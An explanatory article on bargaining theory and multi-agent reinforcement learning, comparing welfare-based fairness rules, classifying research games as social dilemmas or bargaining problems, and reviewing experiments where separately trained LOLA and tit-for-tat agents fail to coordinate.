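In Stastny and colleagues' lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, the equilibrium payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). If the players must pick one of the two, all four rules favour (15, 10), but if lotteries are allowed, the rules no longer all agree. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the results are as follows.

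| Rule | Share of the time at (1, 11) | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | None | 15, 10 |
| Nash | None | 15, 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 9% | 13.76, 10.09 |
| Egalitarian | 33% | 10.33, 10.33 |

Compared with (15, 10), the egalitarian lottery lowers player 1's payoff by 4.67 points and raises player 2's by only a third of a point. This follows from giving the worse-off player absolute priority, though many people would find the sacrifice excessive.

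The same payoffs show why the egalitarian rule is only "usually" monotonic. If (15, 10) were the only available match, the rule would select it, and player 1 would get 15. Adding (1, 11) as a second match would reduce player 1's payoff to 10.33. An egalitarian could avoid this by choosing (10, 10) from the start, but that would be inefficient because it discards five of player 1's points.

### Arguments for a single correct rule

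Each of Nash's axioms looks modest, but together they allow only one solution, the agreement with the largest product of gains. To prove this, Nash rescales the payoffs so that each player gains exactly 1 at that agreement. If the gains in another available agreement added up to more than 2, mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would increase the product, which is already as large as possible. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set in which the gains add up to at most 2. Impartiality and efficiency select (1, 1) in the larger set. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) must also be the solution in the original set.

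Another argument for Nash's solution comes from how people bargain. In Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 model of wage negotiations, which Schellenberg describes, each side weighs the value of its current demand against the risk of a conflict, and the side less willing to take that risk makes a concession. John Harsanyi later showed that this process leads to Nash's solution. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 first demands B and player 2 demands S. Giving in would halve each player's payoff, from 4 to 2 for player 1 and from 2 to 1 for player 2, so both would accept up to a 50% risk of breakdown to avoid it. If they then concede at the same rate, they stay equally willing to take risks until they agree on the fair coin. Alternating offers between very patient players lead to the same solution.

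The philosophical paper *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) rejects both the independence axiom and Zeuthen's model as a basis for principles of justice. The example in which player 2 loses from an improvement in its own payoff is another reason for doubt. A model of concessions predicts what bargainers with given fallbacks will accept, but it doesn't show that the result is fair. The argument is stronger as advice to a principal who wants an agreement that the other side won't resist.

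Harsanyi also gave the best-known argument for utilitarianism. He assumed that a group's preferences between risky options should be as consistent as a rational individual's, and that if every member is indifferent between two options, the group should be too. The group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' payoffs. Harsanyi justified equal weights with a thought experiment in which someone chooses an arrangement without knowing which player they will be. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, this person would expect a payoff of 2.5 from always choosing B, 2.25 from the coin and 2 from always choosing S.

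In the same thought experiment, somebody who wanted to protect themselves against ending up in the worse position would choose S rather than the outcome with the largest average. This choice follows John Rawls's maximin criterion. Binmore and colleagues note that the criterion selects the equal-gains agreement in their experiment.

The weights are also open to dispute. If player 2's payoffs count twice as much as player 1's, every efficient agreement in Bach or Stravinsky has the same weighted total, 6. With a slightly larger weight for player 2, S is best. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if a machine serving two parties can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs. Requiring a rule to maximise a weighted sum therefore excludes almost nothing until somebody fixes the weights.

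Critch's main objection concerns parties with different beliefs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine divides one unit of grain between two owners, and each values a share s at √s. One owner is 90% sure that it will rain, and the other is 90% sure that it won't. A machine that maximizes the sum of their payoffs with fixed, equal weights splits the grain evenly in any weather, which is worth 0.71 to each. If the first owner got all the grain in rain and the second got it all in dry weather, each would expect a payoff of 0.9. Both owners therefore prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the weather, to the even split.

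Critch shows that a Pareto-optimal machine must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict the machine's observations. This is a serious problem for fixed weights if the aim is to get both parties to agree to use the machine. It is less serious if the aim is to actually benefit them, because their conflicting beliefs can't both be right. If the parties have the same beliefs, Harsanyi's weighted sum still applies.

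### What people accept as fair

If most people shared one idea of a fair division, developers could train their agents to follow it. In their earlier draft, Stastny and colleagues described the experimental evidence on whether people share such an idea as "inconclusive", citing Felsenthal and Diskin.

Schellenberg's experiments support that description. Pairs of student volunteers played a two-by-two game in which each outcome was positive, negative or neutral for each player. He designed the game so that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Felsenthal-Diskin solutions would differ when the players could negotiate over a series of rounds. In the first experiment, the pairs negotiated before each of four sets of ten rounds. None of the three solutions consistently predicted the results. Nearly every pair found its own solution, and most stuck to it.

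The second experiment included a single round worth up to ten cents, in which the players could agree to pay each other. Most pairs now split the gains equally, as Felsenthal and Diskin's model predicted. Side payments make this much easier. The efficient outcome with the largest total gave the first player nothing and the second ten cents, and a payment of five cents made their shares equal without reducing the total. Under Nash's rule, the second player would have kept all ten cents, because the first would otherwise have expected to lose ten.

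In a third experiment, Schellenberg rearranged the payoffs to change what would happen without an agreement. The players paid little attention to this outcome, and he concluded that they looked for solutions that were simple, efficient and equal. When they couldn't have all three, some pairs gave up efficiency and others gave up equality. The stakes were tiny, but this pattern closely matches the theoretical dispute, because people who agreed on the principles still ranked them differently.

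Binmore and colleagues tested whether such preferences last. They used 16 groups of 12 people and the set of agreements from which each of the four rules picks a different one. In each game, two players named their demands without seeing each other's. If the demands were compatible, both players received the lottery tickets they had asked for, each of which gave a 1% chance of winning $10. Otherwise they got nothing, except that demands slightly outside the set succeeded with some probability. If players can adjust their demands by arbitrarily small amounts, this exception leaves only equilibria close to Nash's solution.

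Each person first played ten practice games against simulated partners, whose demands gradually moved towards one of the four solutions. They then played 40 games against other people, changing partners and switching between the two roles. The researchers could get groups to start near any of the four solutions, although the utilitarian one was the hardest to establish. But groups that started at the egalitarian or utilitarian solution drifted away from it, and play generally ended at an equilibrium. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution was also an equilibrium, because players could adjust their demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would abandon the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for the Nash solution.

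The failure of the utilitarian solution is surprising because everybody played both roles. Someone who spent half the games in each role would have averaged 6 tickets a game at the utilitarian solution, compared with 5.65 at Nash's solution and 4.1 at the egalitarian one. But each player could gain a little at the utilitarian solution by changing their own demand, and a screen showed them which demand would have done best against recent play. Removing the information about expected winnings made little difference in groups that started at the egalitarian solution, the only groups tested without it.

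After the games, Binmore and colleagues asked the players which demands were fair. The median answer in each group closely matched the median demand at the end of play. The players had probably learned to see their group's habit as fair, so their answers aren't independent evidence for the rule that the habit resembled. Neither team compared people from different cultures, who may have different habits.

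## Which research environments are bargaining problems?

A game's theme is a poor guide to its class. Some games about negotiation have one outcome that every impartial principle favours, while some games about picking up coins don't. A three-step test, which combines the definitions from the earlier sections, helps to sort them:

1. Find the Pareto-optimal payoff profiles that the players can reach in equilibrium.
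2. See which of these profiles the four welfare functions (utilitarian, egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky) select.
3. If the selections differ, pair an agent that follows one with an agent that follows another, and check whether some other outcome would be better for both.

If all four functions accept the same profile, the game counts as having a single cooperative outcome. If they don't, and agents that select different profiles clash, the game is an asymmetric bargaining problem with room for normative disagreement. Symmetric bargaining problems lie in between, because they have several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently, but a coin toss or turn-taking satisfies all four functions.

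The clash in the third step leaves neither side better off than if it had given in. Suppose player 1's agent follows plan A, which favours player 1, and player 2's agent follows plan B, which favours player 2. Player 1 can't get more than it would if both agents followed plan B. If it could, it would gain by abandoning its part in plan B, so plan B wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, player 2 can't get more than it would if both followed plan A. Stastny and colleagues use this argument in an appendix to put an upper bound on the payoffs of agents with incompatible welfare functions.

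### Social dilemmas with one cooperative outcome

The repeated prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs has a single cooperative outcome, because all four functions select mutual cooperation. The same is true of the two environments that Leibo and colleagues used to introduce sequential social dilemmas. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The obvious cooperative policy is to leave each other alone and share the apples evenly. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. When either catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Both wolves get the same reward from a joint hunt, so they have nothing to divide.

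In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Suppose both colours appear equally often, the players collect every coin between them, and they are equally quick. Their average payoffs per coin are then as follows.

| Behaviour | Red | Blue |
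|---|---|---|
| Both take only their own colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red takes every coin it can, blue takes only blue | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Both take every coin they can | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. An unequal compromise would also be very wasteful, because if blue lets red take a blue coin, red gains 1 point and blue loses 3, counting the point blue would have earned from the coin. No impartial principle would recommend this when the players are already equal, so the only reasonable norm is for each player to take only coins of its own colour.

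VS-Bench (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of games for testing models that take both images and text as input, includes this game under the name Coin Dilemma. It also includes Monster Hunt, which is based on the stag hunt. A player gets 2 points for eating an apple alone and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone, but if both players meet the monster together, each gets 5. As in the stag hunt, both players prefer the joint hunt.

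### Negotiation games with symmetric values

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) includes two games that look much more like bargaining. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls over several rounds. In each round, each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, depending on its category, and both players know all the values. The players must value at least one category differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. With three equally large categories, each player therefore values one category more than the other player does, and they value the third equally.

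Each player then states how many items of each kind they want, without seeing the other's proposal. If together they ask for more than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. A player who asks for everything therefore never gets less in that round than one who asks for less.

Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, coins, and adds communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both make their proposals simultaneously. After the round, both see the hands and proposals, so a player can find out whether the other lied and respond in later rounds.

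The table shows the average payoffs per round that follow from the rules when there are ten items of each kind. A cooperative player gives up whatever the other player values more and asks for half of anything they value equally. A greedy player always asks for everything.

| Behaviour | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 127.5 each | 50 each |
| One greedy, one cooperative | 141.7 and 68.3 | 52.5 and 25 |
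| Both greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Both games have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Giving each item to the player who values it more produces the largest total payoff and, because the values are symmetric, gives both players the same average payoff. This allocation is therefore optimal under all four welfare functions. Piche and colleagues correctly describe both games as social dilemmas.

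This classification assumes that the principals judge the game as a whole. A single round of Trust-and-Split is an asymmetric bargaining problem, because each coin is worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The utilitarian rule gives all ten coins to the player who values them more, for payoffs of 100 and 0. Nash's rule, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, gives each player five coins, for payoffs of 50 and 5. The egalitarian rule gives about nine coins to the player who values them less, so each gets about 9 points.

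A developer who applied Nash's rule to every round would therefore train an agent to split the coins evenly. This averages 27.5 points a round, the same as two greedy players get. A partner that expected the player with the higher value to take everything could easily mistake the even split for greed. Applying welfare functions to the whole game, as Stastny and colleagues do, avoids the problem, but separately trained agents benefit only if both developers do so.

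The equilibrium condition in the first step also requires that players don't know which round is last. Piche and colleagues trained on games of fixed length, but they report that random lengths made no difference in practice.

### Conflict without temptation, and conflict with it

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is still a bargaining problem when the players repeat it, with turn-taking in place of the fair coin. If player 1 always chooses B and player 2 alternates between B and S, they match in only half the rounds and average (2, 0.5). Even this partial disagreement leaves both worse off than if they had both always chosen B or had alternated together.

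The game is not a social dilemma, because neither player can gain by causing a mismatch. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2020) draw the same contrast between bargaining and social dilemmas more generally in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*. In their account, a bargainer has no short-term reason to defect, and the difficulty is settling on one of many possible agreements.

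But Stastny and colleagues designed the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game to present both difficulties at once. Two coins appear on the grid at the same time, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin, and each is red or blue. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it, and that player can do so alone.

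The players get the largest total reward by always collecting the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from this than the other. A principal who also cares about equality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a Disagreement coin. A principal who cares only about the total would see this as defection. If that principal's agent retaliates, for example by refusing to collect the next Cooperation coins, both players can end up with nothing.

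This ambiguity makes the game a better model of many real disputes than Bach or Stravinsky. When one side takes more than the other expected, the other has to decide whether the first is trying to exploit it or has a different idea of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who insists on S may be holding out for a concession, but it can't be trying to profit from the mismatch itself.

### Symmetric bargaining problems

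Battle of the Colors, the third mixed-motive game in VS-Bench, is a grid version of Bach or Stravinsky. If the red and blue players both stand on the red block, red gets 2 points and blue gets 1. If both stand on the blue block, blue gets 2 and red gets 1. If they stand on different blocks, neither gets anything, and both blocks move to new random positions. Xu and colleagues recommend the game for studying bargaining and social fairness.

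It is a bargaining problem, but a symmetric one. Each match earns the players 3 points in total, whichever block they choose, so their combined score depends only on how quickly they match. Always going to the block that both can reach sooner saves time, and because the blocks appear at random, each player gets its favourite about equally often. The rule therefore suits both someone who wants the largest total and someone who wants equality. When Xu and colleagues asked models to act for the common good, they similarly told them to go to the nearest block regardless of colour.

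Separately trained agents could still fail here, for example if one goes to the nearest block and the other expects them to take turns. But their principals would have no reason to defend either convention on principle, and each could accept the other's without expecting to lose out.

Divide-the-grid, by Schmid and colleagues, is also symmetric. Two players walk across a grid, and each claims the cells it steps on. If either steps on a cell the other has claimed, the game ends and both get −1. Otherwise, each player's payoff is its share of the cells. An equal division satisfies every impartial principle, but players who agree on equal shares can still collide if one expects to divide the grid into left and right halves and the other into top and bottom.

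In the same paper's seller-buyer game, the seller sets the lowest price it will accept and the buyer sets the highest price it will pay. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the buyer's price. Any price they agree on divides the same total gain, so splitting it equally doesn't reduce the total. The principles would conflict less here than in Bach or Stravinsky if both sides knew how much the product was worth. But in one version only the seller knows the product's quality, so the buyer can't tell whether a high price reflects high quality or an unfair demand.

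### Items with private values

Dividing items is harder when the players' values differ in an unbalanced way and neither knows the other's. An influential example is the negotiation game in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), in which agents take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items without knowing each other's values. Piche and colleagues adapted this game to create Split No-Comm. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) uses a game similar to the original, built with OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. Players alternate offers until one accepts, and their payoffs shrink by 1% with each bargaining round. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get nothing.

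In a small invented example of the conflict, the pool contains one book and three hats. Player 1 values the book at 4 and each hat at 2, and player 2 values the book at 1 and each hat at 3. The whole pool is therefore worth 10 to each player. Both of the efficient divisions that matter give the book to player 1.

| Division of the hats | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
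| Player 2 gets all three | 4, 9 | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| Player 1 gets one, player 2 gets two | 6, 6 | 12 | 6 | 36 |

A utilitarian would choose the first division and an egalitarian the second. The two divisions have equal Nash products, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule favours the second because each player's best possible payoff is 10. If player 1's agent insists on one hat and player 2's agent insists on all three, they reach the deadline and get nothing.

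Nguyen and Wellman are also correct to call their game symmetric, because they mean the game before the players learn their values. At that point, each player is equally likely to be on either side of the example above, so both would prefer the division with the larger total, which gives each an expected 6.5 points, to the equal division, which gives each 6. They disagree only after one player learns that it would get 4 points from the division with the larger total.

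Players in a single negotiation would have trouble keeping to the plan they both preferred beforehand. Because the values are private, player 1 could claim to value the hats more than it does, and the negotiation ends before player 2 can respond to the lie. Trust-and-Split avoids this problem because it reveals the hands after each round and the same players continue. The two kinds of game therefore belong in different classes, although both involve dividing items with private values.

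Diplomacy, a board game that AI researchers have used extensively, is harder to classify. Seven players control the great powers of Europe and compete for territory. They write their orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. No power starts much stronger than the others, so players usually need allies to advance. Stastny and colleagues write that the game contains implicit bargaining problems.

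When final scores are shares of one fixed prize, as they are under common scoring systems, every outcome of Diplomacy is Pareto-optimal, so the seven players as a group can't fail in the way the third step requires. But two neighbours who could profitably attack a third still have to agree on who gets which territory. If they fail to, both do worse and the third player benefits. Diplomacy is therefore a competitive game made up of many bargaining problems between changing groups, and an agent's overall score wouldn't show how well it handles any one of them.

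### Three uncertain cases from Melting Pot

Melting Pot, an evaluation suite from DeepMind, tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners, so it is a natural place to look for bargaining failures. Several of its environments could be either bargaining problems or single-outcome social dilemmas, depending on details that the word "dilemma" doesn't specify.

In its version of chicken, players collect tokens for the aggressive or the peaceful action, then confront each other for payoffs that depend on their tokens. One variant pairs the same two players throughout, and another puts eight players in an arena. With the payoffs from earlier, (3, 3) for mutual cooperation and (4, 1) when only player 1 defects, two players who can retaliate should always cooperate, whichever of the four functions they follow. If a lone defection paid (5, 2) instead, taking turns to defect would average 3.5 each and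 be best under all four functions. In both cases there is one best way to share the payoffs. When players can't recognise or punish a particular opponent, each encounter resembles a single round, where the efficient equilibria are the two in which one player gives way, so the arena is closer to a symmetric bargaining problem.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. Researchers usually treat this as a public goods dilemma, but even when all the players accept that the river needs cleaning, they still have to decide who will do it.

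The answer depends on how much time players lose when they change places. In a simplified two-player example, a permanent cleaner gets 2 points a round from the few apples it has time to pick, and a permanent harvester gets 8. Nobody gets anything if neither cleans. If the players take turns, they lose some time walking between the river and the orchard, and each averages 4.5. Fixed roles give the larger total, 10 instead of 9, but rotation is much better for the worse-off player. A coin toss at the start to assign permanent roles would satisfy both principles, since each player could expect 5. Without a shared coin, agents trained to rotate might meet agents trained to specialise, and each might wait for the other to clean. If walking took no time, rotation would satisfy everyone.

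Allelopathic Harvest (Köster, McKee et al., 2020) is the clearest bargaining problem of the three. Players can replant berry patches in different colours, and berries of a colour ripen faster when more patches have that colour. Everyone therefore benefits if one colour dominates, but the players have different favourites. In the Melting Pot version, half of the 16 players prefer red berries and half prefer green, and a berry of a player's preferred colour is worth 2 points instead of 1.

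When the groups are equal in size, red and green are symmetric, so a coin toss between them would be fair. If ten players preferred red and six preferred green, a utilitarian would choose red, while an egalitarian might want each colour to dominate half of the time, even though switching would mean replanting the field. The environment is also a social dilemma, because replanting takes time that a player could spend eating, and everyone would rather leave it to others.

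### Social dilemmas with unequal payoffs

The standard conditions for a social dilemma don't require the players to have the same payoffs. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if each player's own payoffs meet the conditions but the players differ in at least one payoff, such as what they get from mutual cooperation.

In one of their examples, two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, and one has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Mutual cooperation gives (−1, −6), and mutual defection gives (−2, −7). If the prisoner with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, the payoffs are (−3, −5). The defector still has the lower payoff, so an agent that compared raw rewards would conclude that the cooperator had the unfair advantage.

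Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's payoffs so that its worst is 0 and its best is 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each prisoner 0.67, and mutual defection gives each 0.33. During training, the method estimates an agent's range from the lowest and highest values its smoothed recent rewards have reached so far.

This example has a single cooperative outcome under the test, even without rescaling. The extra five years apply to every outcome, so mutual cooperation saves each prisoner one year relative to mutual defection, the disagreement point. All four welfare functions select mutual cooperation.

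An asymmetric version of the Coin Game, also by Demir and colleagues, gives a different result. One player gets 1.5 points for any coin it takes, and the other gets 0.5. The high-reward player loses 3 points when the other takes a coin of its colour, while the low-reward player loses 1 point when its own colour is taken. Under the same assumptions as before, if both players keep to their own colour, the high-reward player averages 0.75 points per coin and the low-reward player averages 0.25. If both take every coin they can, both average 0.

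| Standard | Pattern of play | High-reward player | Low-reward player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and rescaled fairness | Both take only their own colour | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Egalitarian | The low-reward player also takes a fifth of the other's coins | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The utilitarian rule only just accepts the first pattern. When the high-reward player takes one of the other player's coins, it gains 1.5 points and the other loses 1. The net gain of 0.5 is the same as if the low-reward player had collected the coin. If the difference between the players' rewards were slightly larger, the utilitarian rule would favor the high-reward player taking the other's coins.

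Under the egalitarian pattern, the high-reward player loses 0.45 points per coin and the low-reward player gains only 0.05, so most people would probably prefer the first pattern. The egalitarian pattern is still an impartial standard, however, and it conflicts with the first. An agent that expects both players to keep to their own colour would treat the low-reward player's extra coins as defection, and retaliation could reduce both players' payoffs to zero. The game is therefore an asymmetric bargaining problem for principals who disagree about whether to compare raw or rescaled payoffs.

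Demir and colleagues regard equality in raw rewards as a mistake that encourages disadvantaged agents to defect. Their training results support the claim about defection, but whether equality is a mistake depends on the earlier dispute about scale invariance. A coin may actually benefit one player less, or the players may only be measuring rewards in different units. A better algorithm can't resolve a disagreement between principals about which is true.

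Giving players unequal abilities, rather than unequal rewards, doesn't necessarily create such a dispute. In another variant, coins are worth the same to both players, but if one particular player takes a coin of the other's colour, only coins of that player's own colour appear for the next 25 steps. The player gains this advantage only by defecting. If both players take only coins of their own colour, their payoffs are equal and their total is the largest possible, so the game has a single cooperative outcome even though it meets the definition of an asymmetric social dilemma.

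### How the environments compare

The table shows the test result for each environment separately from what its developers, or other researchers where noted, have written about it. Few of the environments are clearly asymmetric bargaining problems, and Stastny and colleagues built two of those themselves. Experiments on normative disagreement therefore rely on a small set of environments.

| Environment | Researchers' description | Result of the test |
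|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Social dilemma | Single outcome with standard payoffs |
| Gathering, Wolfpack | Sequential social dilemmas | Single outcome |
| Coin Game | Social dilemma, not an asymmetric bargaining problem | Single outcome |
| Monster Hunt | Based on the stag hunt | Single outcome |
| Split No-Comm, Trust-and-Split | Social dilemmas | Single outcome if principals judge the whole game |
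| Repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Asymmetric bargaining problem, not a social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Both | Asymmetric bargaining problem with a temptation to defect |
| Battle of the Colors | Suitable for studying bargaining | Symmetric bargaining problem |
| Divide-the-grid | Bargaining | Symmetric bargaining problem |
| Item division with private values | Negotiation or symmetric bargaining | Often asymmetric once players know their values |
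| Diplomacy | Contains implicit bargaining problems, according to Stastny and colleagues | Bargaining between allies, but not in the game as a whole |
| Melting Pot's chicken | Social dilemma | Single outcome if players can retaliate, otherwise close to a symmetric bargaining problem |
| Cleanup | Social dilemma | Depends on the cost of changing roles and on whether players share a coin |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Agents with different preferences | Bargaining problem, symmetric only if the groups are equal |
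| Asymmetric sequential social dilemmas | Social dilemmas with unequal players | Varies, and the Coin Game with unequal rewards is an asymmetric bargaining problem |

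## What happens when separately trained agents meet in a bargaining problem?

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games and then paired agents from separate training runs, without letting them learn any further. Two of the games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome. The other two, repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, are bargaining problems.

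The researchers used two learning algorithms that others had designed to produce cooperation in social dilemmas. Ordinary selfish learning would have been a poor test because it already fails in the prisoner's dilemma.

### LOLA: anticipating the partner's next step

A simple learning agent adjusts its policy in the direction that would raise its own payoff if its partner's policy stayed the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents usually end up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method that accounts for the partner's learning.

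Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that define the two policies. A LOLA agent tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own payoff after the partner has taken one learning step, Δθ₂. If each policy had only one adjustable number, the agent would change its own by

δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where δ is the size of the agent's own steps and η is the assumed size of the partner's. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains if the partner's policy shifts, and the last factor measures how the agent's own policy affects the direction of that shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains if its partner cooperates more, and the partner will learn to cooperate more if cooperation pays. The second term therefore pushes the agent towards rewarding cooperation.

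Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged a payoff of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 they would get from full cooperation. Pairs of simple learners averaged −1.98. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

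LOLA's formula requires the partner's policy parameters and rewards, so a principal who trains an agent alone must simulate a partner. In the 2021 experiments, the simulated partner was another LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the partner's behaviour, but the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour fell to about 60%.

### Tit-for-tat for longer games

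In the Coin Game, no single move counts as "cooperate", so an agent can't play tit-for-tat by copying its partner's last move. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts tit-for-tat to such games by training two policies. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and the punishing policy comes from ordinary selfish training.

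During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. At each step, it estimates how much its partner gained by deviating from the cooperative action and adds that gain to a running debit. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishing policy until the partner has lost a chosen multiple, greater than one, of what it gained. The agent then cooperates again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a partner that defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1, so the debit is 1. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner one point less than mutual cooperation would. If the chosen factor is 1.5, two rounds of punishment are enough.

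The approximate tit-for-tat agent tolerates harmless differences in behavior because it measures gains instead of actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared it with an agent that switches permanently to the punishing policy after any departure from its own idea of cooperation. In the Coin Game, two of these stricter agents averaged 2 points each, two approximate tit-for-tat agents averaged 63, and two unconditional cooperators averaged 68.

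Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable, so that one player's half of any cooperative plan works with the other player's half of any other such plan, and that all such plans divide the rewards in the same way. This assumption fails in bargaining problems. Lerer and Peysakhovich noted that without it the players would also have to agree on how to split the gains. They left that problem aside, but suggested that a developer could replace the sum of rewards with another objective.

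Stastny and colleagues trained some agents on the utilitarian welfare function and others on one that penalises inequality. They also made the punishment harsher by using a policy that minimises the partner's reward, whereas the original punishing policy optimises only the agent's own reward. Each agent still followed only one welfare function, whatever its partner did.

### Penalising inequality and measuring success

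The inequity-averse welfare function is

V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|,

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the players' rewards, with older rewards counting for less, and β sets the size of the penalty. E stands for the expected value.

Suppose the running totals cover only the current round. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, always choosing B, with payoffs (4, 1), then scores 5 − 3β a round. Always choosing S, with payoffs (2, 2), scores 4, which is higher if β is above one third. Alternating between the two scores 4.5 − 1.5β, halfway between the other scores. Under this function, alternating therefore never scores higher than both.

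The experiment therefore paired the two ends of the efficient range. Stastny and colleagues say in their draft that they chose the functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly.

To compare games on a common scale, the researchers measured how far each pair of agents had got from the disagreement point towards the best possible value of each welfare function in the experiment. The pair's normalised score is the highest of these figures. Judging every game by total reward, for example, would have assumed an answer to the question the agents disagree about.

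For instance, if both players always choose S, their total is 4 out of a possible 5, or 0.8. On the inequity-averse function, they reach 4 out of a possible 4, so their normalised score is 1. A pair that always mismatches scores 0.

The score favours either extreme over the middle. With β = 1, a fair coin toss between B and S gets 4.5/5 = 0.9 on the utilitarian function and 3/4 = 0.75 on the other, so its normalised score is only 0.9, even though it is efficient and both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select it.

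### Results in Bach or Stravinsky

The clearest numbers come from the March 2021 draft, in which Stastny and colleagues trained each kind of agent 40 times. The table gives average payoffs per round in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The last column follows from the payoffs, because half of player 1's payoff plus all of player 2's equals 3 when the players match on either option and 0 when they don't.

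| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 | Nearly 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
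| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

LOLA agents from different runs did slightly worse together than two players who each toss their own coin every round. Such players would match half the time and average (1.5, 0.75). The LOLA agents' averages were also close to 4/3 and 2/3, the payoffs each player could have guaranteed itself whatever the other did. Training had taught these agents to work with one particular partner, which gave them roughly no benefit when they were paired with agents from other runs.

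But the LOLA agents had no welfare function, so their result isn't really a disagreement about fairness. In self-play, nearly all pairs ended up close to always playing B, always playing S, or alternating between the two. The pattern varied from run to run, much as separate pairs settled on different levers in the lever game.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that research on such mismatches aims to find learning rules that lead separate developers to compatible policies without contacting each other. In Bach or Stravinsky, such a rule would also have to favour one player.

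The tit-for-tat agents isolate the effect of the welfare function much better. Agents with the same function lost almost nothing when paired with an agent they hadn't trained with, but agents with different functions never coordinated, regardless of which player had which function. If player 1 is inequity-averse and player 2 is utilitarian, player 1 insists on S and player 2 on B. Each wants the option that is better for the other, so both can get nothing even if neither is selfish.

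The zero is unsurprising, because an agent that always chooses B can't match one that always chooses S. It was less obvious that agents with the same function would be compatible across runs. However, Stastny and colleagues report in the 2021 paper's appendix that they discarded runs in which utilitarian training in this game produced agents that both chose S. A careful developer might do the same, since such agents haven't learned what they were supposed to. A developer who didn't check would face more failures. For example, if a fifth of utilitarian agents chose S, two of them from separate runs would mismatch 32% of the time.

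### No response, or the wrong one

An approximate tit-for-tat agent doesn't treat a mismatch in Bach or Stravinsky as defection. Suppose player 1 is such an agent and chooses B, while player 2 chooses S. Player 2 gets 0 but would have got 1 by choosing B, so its gain from deviating is −1. The debit therefore never reaches the threshold, and player 1 keeps choosing B.

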